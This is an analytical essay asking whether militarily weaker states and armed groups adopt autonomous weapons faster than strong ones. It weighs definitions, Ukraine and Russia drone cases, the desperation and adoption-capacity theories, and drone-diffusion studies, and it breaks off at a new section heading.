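# Do weaker military actors adopt autonomous weapons faster than strong ones?

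## What "weaker", "autonomous" and "faster" mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones have existed for decades (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026), including the air-defence guns that navies have carried since the 1980s. The newer ones are mostly drones, and some are cheap. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, sorts autonomous weapons into three classes by sophistication and suggests that armed groups could already build the simplest.

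A poor army or militia that can get autonomous weapons may want them more than a rich army does. An outnumbered force has an obvious use for a drone that needs no pilot, and it may be less willing to accept rules that require a person to confirm each strike. The hypothesis is therefore that states and armed groups at a military disadvantage adopt autonomous weapons sooner, more widely or with fewer limits than strong militaries do. If so, arms-control diplomacy that concentrates on the United States, China and Russia addresses only part of the problem.

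Whether weaker military actors adopt autonomous weapons faster depends a good deal on what those words mean. Ukraine is weaker than Russia, but it is not weak by the standards of most of the world. Most of what its manufacturers sell as "AI drones" are not autonomous weapons in the sense just given. Whether Ukraine is ahead of Russia depends on which date or quantity one compares.

### Who picks the target

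No definition of a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted, and most writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots work together. The definition they cite most often comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that this definition depends on the human's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication. A crude weapon can therefore count as autonomous even when a much more sophisticated one does not.

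A small drone can illustrate the degrees of autonomy. The usual type in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot flies using video from its camera and which often carries explosives. If its builders add a computer that holds the course and finds the way when satellite navigation fails, the drone has onboard navigation. The computer does some of the flying but plays no part in choosing the target.

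With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the onboard computer locks on and steers the rest of the way, even if jamming (radio interference) cuts the link. This last stretch can be fairly long, because the range at which onboard software recognises a target has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Because a person chose the truck, the Pentagon's directive classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous, along with the "fire and forget" missiles that air forces have used for a long time.

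The drone becomes an autonomous weapon when a person decides that trucks in a certain area may be attacked, launches it, and leaves the software to find one. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, which is older than the FPV drone. It is a loitering munition, a one-way armed drone that can wait over an area before it dives on a target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes its operation in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The crew can launch it without knowing where the enemy's radars are. It circles, picks up radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People judged in advance that enemy radars were lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match had to be. But no person picked the particular radar that the Harpy hits, and Sari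 considers that the core of the definition.

Governments have recently moved toward the same definition. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition. On 4 September a United Nations group of experts adopted a report that includes one, called a "characterization", as the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) said that 128 states supported the agreed elements. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of the target. That wording includes the Harpy. Delegates dropped "identify" in May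 2025 and restored it in December.

Some cases are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. The Pentagon's directive lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that a scout spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether a human has still selected the targets if the drones hunt them down one by one.

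Human supervision can also be confused with human approval. Supervision may give a person only a veto, the power to stop an attack, while approval in the strict sense means that the weapon cannot strike until a person confirms the target. The directive counts a weapon with only a veto as autonomous. The same hardware can work either way. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

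Most "AI drones" in Ukraine have the same kind of autonomy as the marked-truck example. "What exists now is task-level autonomy," a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, citing automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. CSIS reached much the same conclusion from dozens of interviews. It found that software takes over particular functions, often through guidance modules that fit many kinds of drone, but seldom the whole sequence of finding, selecting and attacking a target. This is partly because sensors fail in bad weather and software loses targets that move fast or hide under camouflage, and partly because of a decision to keep a person in charge of the strike. A colleague of the programmer said that both sides could already automate more of the sequence but were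 not widely doing so.

Loose use of the word "autonomous" obscures this. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS did its interviews, and its soldiers used "autonomous" and "unmanned" more or less interchangeably. Manufacturers have their own reasons to prefer "autonomous". Engineers and lawyers also mean different things by autonomy, so *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recommends that every definition state the level it refers to.

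In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from the summer of 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if they use different standards of autonomy. The stricter standard seems to require a machine that takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route and its method of attack. The Pentagon's test requires only that the machine select and strike the target, which even a simple weapon can do. There are no adopters to compare under the strict standard, so the question of who adopts faster makes sense only under the Pentagon's.

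### Weaker than whom

A weaker actor is the side with fewer military resources than its opponent in a given conflict, whatever its rank in the world. This definition uses relative strength rather than absolute strength, which is the budget, forces and industry a country could bring to any war. The hypothesis is about relative strength because being outnumbered is supposed to drive an army to take risks with new weapons.

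Russia, one of the world's largest military powers, is stronger than Ukraine but would be weaker than NATO as a whole. Ukraine faces Russian forces with what CSIS calls "substantial numerical superiority", and the officers CSIS spoke to described replacing soldiers with machines as a matter of survival. Yet Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, which one would not expect of a weak state.

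Israel is harder to classify. It has far fewer people than the Arab states around it but better weapons than any of them, and it is far stronger than Hamas or Hezbollah. So the Harpy can be counted for or against the hypothesis, depending on whether one stresses Israel's small size or its air force. The problem is clearer with Azerbaijan, which is a minor power on a world ranking but was the stronger side in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia had about three million people to Azerbaijan's ten million and no comparable oil income. Azerbaijan's use of loitering munitions in that war therefore counts against the hypothesis.

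Relative strength has more than one dimension. Ukraine is short of soldiers, but CSIS reports that Russian military theorists regard Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, as a Ukrainian advantage. Strength also has to mean strength before the new weapon arrived. Otherwise, a weak army that wins because of its drones would be counted as strong and would no longer be evidence for the hypothesis.

The two kinds of strength also support different explanations. Ukraine is relatively weak and has a capable drone industry, so need or ability could explain early adoption there equally well. Cases with only one of the two are more useful for separating the explanations, such as an armed group with a desperate need and no engineers, or a rich state that is comfortably ahead of its enemy.

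### What counts as faster

Adoption runs from development to first combat use and then fielding at scale, and these stages can be years apart. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". This distinction suits a peacetime army better than one at war, where a unit that tries out ten drones on enemy soldiers is experimenting and fighting at the same time. It seems best to record such a trial as first combat use and to date fielding separately.

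The simplest measure of speed is the date of first use, but that date can depend on a single disputed incident. Few such incidents leave good evidence. Gerald Mako observes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that a drone flying without a data link may leave no operator's log and no video.

A fairer measure might be the delay between a technology becoming available and a military using it, since nobody can adopt what does not exist yet. But the date of availability depends on the kind of weapon. A radar can be located by its own emissions, and Israel had a weapon that could hunt radars by the early 1990s. Telling a tank from a tractor through a cheap camera is much harder, and good free software for it came decades later. A military that fields its first autonomous weapon in 2025 is therefore thirty years late if the weapon hunts radars, but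 quite prompt if it recognizes tanks by camera.

Adoption can also be measured by the share of the force that has the weapon. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Most such enhancements only help with navigation or the final approach, so even this figure doesn't measure the share of autonomous weapons.

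A final measure is how ready a military is to drop human approval. This is the closest to what worries people about autonomous weapons, and the hardest to observe. RUSI judges that for weapons already on the market, progress in autonomy now depends more on will and ethics than on engineering. If so, a military could adopt autonomy overnight by changing an order or a software setting, with no visible change to its weapons.

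The choice between these measures can reverse the result. According to Small Wars Journal, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that around the middle of 2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces sent out a swarm of ten drones that cut their own communications link, searched for Russian soldiers with onboard AI and killed them with no person involved in the final decision. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous and that can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. By date of first use, Ukraine, the weaker side, was ahead by more than half a year.

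If speed is measured by readiness to drop human approval, Russia, the stronger side, leads instead. Ukraine officially says it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement, and it has not confirmed the Chasiv Yar test. Russia has continued to develop the V2U in combat, and CSIS considers it the country closest to full autonomy, free of the ethical and regulatory limits that hold back Western militaries. The balance of forces is the same in both comparisons. Ukraine's lead on the other measure is less certain than Russia's on this one, because it rests on one man in the drone business describing an event that became public two years later. Without his account, Russia leads on both measures.

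### Three explanations

Three competing hypotheses could explain who adopts autonomous weapons quickly. The desperation hypothesis is that military disadvantage itself speeds adoption, so the weaker side in a conflict should adopt first or accept fewer limits. The capacity hypothesis is that money, technical skill and organisation determine who adopts first, whether or not the adopter is losing. The combat-exposure hypothesis is that fighting a capable enemy speeds adoption by both the weaker and the stronger side.

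## The case that weakness speeds adoption

Supporters of the desperation hypothesis argue that weaker countries adopt weapons sooner because delay is more dangerous for them. A secure country can safely wait until a weapon works well. A country that may lose a war next year is at greater risk with every month of delay, so it should take up a weapon earlier in its development, buy more of it and attach fewer conditions to its use. The defence analyst Branko Ruzic makes the boldest recent version of this argument in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article for the US Army War College. Ruzic argues that an army with scarce resources and a tolerance for risk adapts faster than a rich and cautious one.

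### What a weaker army is short of

An outnumbered army is short of people, and an FPV pilot normally flies only one drone at a time. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Ukraine produces four million drones a year. Not all of them are FPV drones, but a country building drones at that rate could run out of trained pilots before it runs out of drones. Terminal guidance should let a less practised pilot hit a moving truck. With autonomous weapons, one soldier could launch drone after drone, and Scharre expects operators eventually to command swarms of hundreds or thousands. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, looks forward to a front line with no people on it, Ruzic reports. A larger army would also like to save pilots, but it can replace them more easily. It is hard to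 tell how much a shortage of pilots has sped up adoption, and advocates of the hypothesis say much more about money.

A country that cannot afford a large air force or enough artillery can get some of the same effects from drones. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, describe drones that stand in for artillery, cruise missiles, torpedoes or bombers. Each is less capable than the weapon it replaces but far cheaper. Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way drone with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres, costs between $20,000 and $50,000. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, writes that one American Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones. If only one in ten of those drones hits its target, they score thirteen hits, from more than four times as far away as the Javelin.

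These sums explain why a poor army would want cheap drones, but people can fly cheap drones by hand. Price favours autonomy only if the onboard computer is cheap too, and it seems to be. By Ruzic's figures, Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that uses smuggled American computer modules for targeting, costs about $30,000 to $35,000 in total.

An army close to defeat may also put up with a weapon that often fails. Ruzic compares the Lancet's class of weapon with the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that flies home after an attack and costs more than $30 million. A Reaper that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target. A $30,000 munition would cost a tenth of that per target if it always hit, and half as much as the Reaper, $150,000, if four out of five missed.

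That calculation leaves out the risk that an autonomous weapon will attack the wrong people. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, expects a threatened country to accept this risk too. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), adding that international law will always clash with this to some extent. He also doubts that human approval is much of a safeguard, because operators almost always feel pressure to defer to the machine. Yet the same article reports that Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages. Few countries face a greater threat to their existence than Ukraine, so either Hoskins's prediction is too strong or Ukrainian units don't always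 follow the rule.

Threat may affect testing more than it affects approval rules. Ruzic writes that Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while Ukraine can bring commercial technology into combat within weeks. In his view, officials and the public tolerate this only because the country's existence is under threat, and other countries could copy parts of the system but not all of it.

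Strong militaries also have old programmes to protect. Scharre's best example is the US Navy's plan for a combat drone that would fly from aircraft carriers. Deck space is limited, so each drone would have displaced a piloted fighter. In Scharre's account, the navy protected pilots' jobs by turning the drone into a tanker that refuels those fighters, and gave up much of the extra reach that a combat drone would have provided. The problem extends well beyond the navy. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Countries without carriers don't face opposition from carrier pilots, but poor armies have bureaucracies and proud old branches of their own, and they may find it harder to pay for a new programme while they keep the old ones.

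### Fear of defeat in theory

The idea that fear makes armies innovate is much older than drones. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* tested two theories by comparing how France, Britain and Germany prepared for war during the interwar years. Organisation theory predicts that armed forces will keep to familiar routines because change threatens careers and creates uncertainty. Balance-of-power theory predicts that when a foreign threat grows, political leaders will intervene in military matters and push for change.

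Barry Posen concluded that armed forces seldom reform themselves unless they have been defeated or civilians intervene, and that civilians intervene when they fear defeat. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* describes this as innovation from the top down. In Britain, ministers backed fighters and radar although the air force preferred bombers, and the country had a working air defence by 1940. In Posen's theory, fear of defeat makes innovation possible but doesn't guarantee it. France had at least as much to fear from Germany and kept a slow, rigid way of fighting.

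Leaders who expect to lose may also take risks to save their own jobs. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, model the relation between a head of government and the people who can remove them. The public knows less than the leader about whether a war is wise, so it has to judge by results and punish leaders who lose in order to deter reckless wars. This gives a losing leader a reason to fight on, because stopping means certain removal and continuing might bring some luck. Such "gambling for resurrection" can prolong a war that a well-informed public would end.

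The gamble in that model is the decision to keep fighting. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) applies the idea to how a country fights, and mentions a new weapon as one way to gamble. In its model, a leader stays in office if more than half of the "selectorate", the people whose support the leader needs, remain supportive. When support is near half, a slightly better or worse outcome makes a big difference to the leader's chances of staying. When support is far below half, a further loss hardly matters because the leader is almost certain to lose office anyway.

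An example using their formula shows how this works. Suppose that the selectorate has 200 members, that the outcome of the war runs from 0 (total defeat) to 1 (total victory), and that each member's chance of supporting the leader equals the outcome. A leader heading for an outcome of 0.45 has about a 24 per cent chance of staying in office. If a new weapon is equally likely to raise the outcome to 0.55 or lower it to 0.35, the average outcome is unchanged, but the leader's chance of staying in office rises to 39 per cent. For a leader heading for 0.55, a gamble of the same size lowers the chance from 76 per cent to 61. The losing leader therefore has reason to use an unreliable weapon that the winning leader would rather keep in testing.

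Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision in early 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders knew it would probably bring the United States into the war, but went ahead because they were desperate for a peace they could survive politically.

Prospect theory, from psychology, leads to a similar prediction. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the theory in 1979, proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks when they face losses. In one of their experiments, 80 per cent of people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost more on average. The experiment involved individuals and imaginary money, so it is weak evidence about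 war cabinets. Goemans and Fey's model doesn't depend on prospect theory, since the leaders in it gamble for purely political reasons.

The difficulty in using any of these theories to support the desperation hypothesis is that they are about leaders who are losing or afraid of losing, and strong countries have such leaders too. Germany in 1917 was one of the strongest military powers in the world. Russia "expected an easy victory" in Ukraine, according to the summary of Foreign Affairs' *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026), and then met repeated setbacks. If the Russian government measures the war against that expectation, it may see itself as losing even though its army is larger. In that case, prospect theory predicts that it will gamble too.

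### A decision rule with invented numbers

A simple inequality captures the argument about stakes. It is only an illustration. A state adopts a weapon when

r × L > K + d × E

Here L is the value of what the state would lose in a defeat, and r is how much the weapon cuts the chance of defeat, so r × L is the expected benefit. K is the cost of getting the weapon. E is the harm its errors cause later, such as dead civilians or attacks on the state's own troops, and d is the weight the state gives to that harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight).

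Suppose that defeat would cost a threatened state $1,000 billion, but would cost a secure state fighting a distant war only $100 billion. The weapon costs either state $10 billion, leads to later errors that cost another $30 billion, and cuts the chance of defeat by five percentage points. The threatened state counts later errors at a quarter of their cost. Its benefit is 0.05 × 1,000 = $50 billion and its costs are 10 + 0.25 × 30 = $17.5 billion, so it adopts the weapon. The secure state counts errors in full, so its costs would be 10 + 30 = $40 billion. Its benefit would be only 0.05 × 100 = $5 billion, so it declines.

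This shows who adopts, but the hypothesis is also about who adopts sooner. Suppose the weapon is useless at first and improves, with r rising by one percentage point a year. Each state then adopts when r passes (K + d × E) / L. The table gives the results for several versions of the two states, with amounts in billions of dollars and E fixed at 30.

| State | L | K | d | r needed | Years until adoption |
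|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.75% | 1.75 |
| Threatened, counts errors in full | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 4% | 4 |
| Threatened, must first build an industry | 1,000 | 60 | 0.25 | 6.75% | 6.75 |
| Secure, discounts errors | 100 | 10 | 0.25 | 17.5% | 17.5 |
| Secure | 100 | 10 | 1 | 40% | 40 |

The threatened state adopts first because its L is higher. This holds even if it cares as much about errors as the secure state does, so the hypothesis doesn't depend on desperate governments being ruthless. But a strong state can have a high L too. If the secure state came to fear that it could lose $1,000 billion in a war with an equal, it would adopt after four years instead of forty.

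The table also assumes, contrary to the capacity hypothesis, that the weapon improves equally fast for everyone. A weak state with few engineers might get a much worse version. If its r rose by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, the state would adopt after 17.5 years, long after a strong state that feared a major war.

### Gaining from a weapon and having it first

The best-known writers on cheap drones think access has become much more equal. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who used to work on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, uses the term "precise mass" to describe armies' ability to have accurate weapons in large numbers because commercial manufacturing, precision guidance and AI have become cheap. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he says that essentially any country and some armed groups can now carry out precise strikes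 of some kind. For almost two years, the Houthis, who control part of Yemen, fired drones that cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 at ships in the Red Sea, and the US Navy shot them down with $2 million missiles.

Scharre makes the same argument about the war between the United States and Iran in early 2026, writing that drones and AI give smaller states and armed groups a chance to "punch above their weight". American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran replied with over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, which destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and used up interceptors that will take years to replace. The Atlantic Council's *The Iran conflict exposes the new cost curve of war* also credits cheap drones, satellite images and cyber tools with helping weaker militaries offset stronger ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators see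 Iran's campaign as a playbook for weaker states.

All of this is good evidence that weak countries gain from cheap drones. It is much weaker evidence that they adopt autonomous weapons first, because a country can gain a great deal from a weapon that it gets last. The United States and a few others had precision guidance about fifty years ago, for example, and American forces used it to dismantle Iraq's army in 1991. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) finds that precise weapons are now "much more widely available to weak powers" than before, so the weak have narrowed the gap, but decades after the strong adopted the technology.

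Horowitz doesn't claim that weakness makes a country adopt faster. He and Lauren Kahn write that precise mass could do as much for the most powerful countries, if they invested in it, as for Iran or Ukraine, though the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding such weapons. He also warns that leading powers often fall behind out of complacency. But he says the winners in periods like this one tend to be militaries that are both wealthy and good at reorganising themselves, which is closer to the capacity hypothesis.

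The Shahed is better evidence that weaker actors sometimes adopt first. Iran was supplying these drones to Russia years before the United States had an equivalent. The American version, LUCAS, is a reverse-engineered Shahed that went through the Pentagon's buying process in eighteen months and was first used in combat against Iran. Scharre's production figures also support this view. The American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's, yet the US Army is acquiring 50,000 drones while Ukraine makes four million a year. He attributes this to an "existential sense of urgency".

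However, neither comparison is about autonomous weapons. A Shahed attacks the target its crew set, and few of Ukraine's drones choose their own targets. Ukraine is also at war on its own territory, so its drone output could be a result of the fighting rather than its weakness. The United States has moved quickly in wartime too. In 2007, after years of delay, its defence secretary made it a priority to supply armoured vehicles that would protect soldiers from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half.

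Even if weaker countries did place fewer limits on their weapons, weakness might not be the reason. Horowitz worries most about autocracies, which distrust their own people and so have more reason to use AI to "cut people out". That incentive would apply to China and Russia as much as to Iran.

Ruzic comes closest to arguing that hardship makes a military adopt autonomy faster, but his main example is Russia, the stronger side in its war with Ukraine. Sanctions limited Russia's access to advanced chips, so it developed the Lancet by using it in combat, and the manufacturer answered operators' complaints within weeks. By mid-2024 Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit their targets. The Lancet is evidence that a shortage of parts can speed development, but it is weak evidence that military disadvantage does. Ruzic concedes that scarcity can also make an army worse when it cuts off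 essential technology or talent. He infers from exercises and official writings that China, which has plenty of money and factories, is learning to adapt just as fast in peacetime. If he is right about China, a military doesn't need to be weak, or even at war, to adopt autonomy quickly.

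## The case that money, skill and organisation speed adoption

An army that badly needs a new weapon may still be unable to pay for it, build it or use it well. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the capacity hypothesis concerns the weapon's cost and how soon a particular military can make it work, much more than what the country would lose in a defeat.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz set out the main version of this argument in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. In his adoption-capacity theory, the price of each unit and the amount of organisational change required determine how a military innovation spreads. The price tends to be lower if civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. A military may also have to change how it recruits, trains, promotes and commands people before it can use the innovation well.

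Organisational capacity is harder to measure than money, so Horowitz looks for signs of it. Old organisations tend to resist change because more people in them can block it. Organisations that fund experiments have practice in trying new things. How a military defines its job also matters. An air force that thinks its job is to keep enemy aircraft away can give up piloted fighters more easily than one that thinks its job is to fly them.

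The theory applies mainly after the "demonstration point", when an innovation's performance in war convinces other militaries that it works. Before then, even a capable military may hold back because it doubts the innovation. Afterwards, most militaries want the innovation or a way to counter it, and whether they can get it depends on their capacity.

Prussia issued a breech-loading rifle to its soldiers in 1848. They could reload it lying down and fire three to five times as fast as with a muzzle-loader, but for years only a few of Prussia's allies copied it. The demonstration point came when Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 all but a few states had adopted such a rifle, as Hariri and Wingender (2025) report in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*. Artillery, tanks and fighter aircraft did not reach every country even within fifty years. Hariri and Wingender think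 price is probably one reason, since a rifle costs far less than a tank.

The table combines the two requirements. Its examples of carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing come from Horowitz's book. The rifle is added here, and it fits its place in the table only roughly, because armies had to change some of their tactics to use it.

| Cost per unit | Organisational change | Example | Who should adopt early |
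|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Aircraft carriers | A few rich and adaptable militaries |
| High | Small | Nuclear weapons | Rich states, and poor ones that put much of their money into it |
| Low | Large | Suicide bombing | Young or adaptable organisations, rich or poor |
| Low | Small | Breech-loading rifles | Almost everyone |

The theory therefore predicts slow adoption by weak actors only when a weapon is expensive. If a cheap weapon requires a lot of organisational change, a weak actor may even adopt it before a strong one. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to find people willing to die and rebuild its operations around them. Horowitz found that older groups were less likely to adopt it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods, never made it part of their campaigns.

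This makes the desperation hypothesis hard to test, because a young force with few old habits could adopt autonomous weapons faster than a large, established army without being desperate. The two explanations lead to different predictions only in less common cases. If adaptability drives adoption, a young force should adopt quickly even when it is winning, and a rigid old army should adopt slowly even when it is close to defeat.

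Autonomous weapons fall in different rows of the table. A terminal-guidance module for an FPV drone is cheap, and pilots can learn to use it with little change to the rest of the army. A jet-powered drone that fights alongside piloted aircraft is expensive and would change how an air force trains and commands. A swarm of small drones that finds its own targets might be cheap to buy but hard to adopt, because commanders would need new ways to keep their own soldiers out of its path and to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. On this theory, weak actors should adopt the module quickly and the jet slowly. A military's age and habits should matter more than its wealth in adopting the swarm.

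### What a drone needs around it

In 2016 the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that owning drones is much easier than fighting a war with them. They published the full argument in *Security Studies* and a short version as *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* A country has to build a good aircraft, obtain advanced parts for it and provide the support it needs in use. They think earlier writers on drones had neglected the support.

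By their count, a single large drone such as the American Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground to run its communications and computers and use its data. It also needs satellites to fly far from its base, and a military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, flew only 3 per cent of the surveillance missions but helped American forces track and destroy 40 per cent of Iraq's tanks. Satellites carried its pictures to command centres, which passed the targets to jets, so a country that bought only the drone would have gained very little.

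Gaining experience also takes time. Israel has flown drones since the 1970s, but Gilli and Gilli argue that it learned to exploit them fully only after its forces did poorly against Hezbollah in 2006. Even the United States, which has far more practice than any other country, attributed about 40 per cent of its drone crashes to human error.

Some rich countries have failed to build their own military drones. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), describe how France spent about fifteen years trying to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones before it gave up and bought Reapers in 2013. They add that Turkey had not managed to produce its own version of the Predator, the Reaper's simpler predecessor, and was also trying to buy Reapers.

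Later events undercut the Turkish example. By 2021 Turkey had become the world's largest supplier of military drones, according to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works. All six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 bought the armed Turkish Bayraktar TB2. A country's capacity can evidently change a lot in five years, and countries that lack it can buy from one that has it.

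Gilli and Gilli's distinction between owning drones and using them well has held up better. They compare counting drones without the support they need to counting a country's trains without looking at its railway lines. Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers instead of fighters from the Islamic State (ISIS), though people often cited Iraq in 2016 as proof that any air force could carry out drone strikes.

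It is less clear how much of this applies to autonomous weapons. Gilli and Gilli thought it did apply. A 2014 draft of their article, which the law professor Kenneth Anderson discusses in *Readings* (2014), covers loitering munitions as well as larger drones and concludes that fears about the spread of autonomous weapons are probably exaggerated. But autonomy reduces some of the support a drone needs. Many of the people who support a Reaper study the large amounts of data it sends home. A Harpy finds its target radar without sending video to anyone, so its users do not need the analysts or the satellite link. Anderson makes the related point that an elaborate network gives an enemy many places to attack, which creates pressure to automate parts of it.

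Some of the support is still necessary, though. Somebody has to find out roughly where the enemy is, maintain the weapons and update the software.

### The first countries to develop drones

Threat and capacity may matter at different stages. In *How to become a first mover?*, Moritz Weiss (2017) traces the development of military drones in Israel and the United States from the 1970s. He concludes that security threats first made the two governments interested in drones, but that the governments needed capacity to succeed. Some of the technology came from other countries through political arrangements, and some from other industries. Existing weapons programmes and people who stood to lose from the change held development back for a while.

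Israel's drone programmes were tiny beside the American ones, so capacity in this sense doesn't require a superpower's budget. This helps the desperation hypothesis, since a small, threatened country could still go first. But Weiss studied two countries that both succeeded, so the study can't show how many threatened countries wanted drones just as much and failed to get them. France had money and a first-rate arms industry and still failed, so capacity doesn't guarantee success.

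### Who obtained armed drones

Statistical studies can include the countries that failed or never tried. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, compiled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than governments that mix features of the two. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it obtained the most advanced models. As in Weiss's account, security threats made countries want the technology, but wanting it was not enough to get the best versions.

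In a later study, *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) examine which countries around the world pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Up to 2010, being a democracy made no significant difference to either. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. They attribute this change to China, which had begun to export armed drones. They also find that countries seeking international status were more likely to pursue armed drones, a motive that has little to do with desperation or skill.

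*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), a Foreign Affairs article by the same three researchers, republished in the magazine Majalla, shows the size of the change more clearly. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Eighteen more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies at the time. Over the whole period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

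American policy helps explain the gap. Under a voluntary 1987 arrangement meant for missiles, the United States mostly avoided exporting drones that could carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. In those years it exported armed drones only to France. China was not a member of the arrangement and attached fewer conditions to its sales.

Need does not easily explain this pattern. Many of the buyers had dangerous enemies before 2011, but they acquired armed drones when a seller offered them. Their own industries did not have to improve first, so the pattern doesn't fit a narrow version of the capacity hypothesis either. Treating access to a willing seller as part of a country's capacity makes more sense, and would also fit the longer history. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on the Journal of Politics blog, reports that non-Western countries have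 adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology since at least 1850, because a government can buy a weapon without having the science or factories to make it.

A threatened country is not always the weaker side, so the finding that threats raise demand does not necessarily support the desperation hypothesis. A government that fights insurgents usually has many more soldiers and much more money than they do. Turkey has used armed drones against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria against Boko Haram and Iraq against ISIS, and in each case the stronger side adopted them to deal with a threat. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected this kind of use in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, because drones are too vulnerable to air defences to win many wars between states.

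None of these studies measures autonomy. The armed drones in them are mostly large, remotely piloted aircraft, and the data end before Ukraine and Russia began using FPV drones in huge numbers. The results are good evidence about who could obtain an expensive drone when few countries sold them, but much weaker evidence about who will first let a $500 drone choose its own target.

### Who would want autonomous weapons

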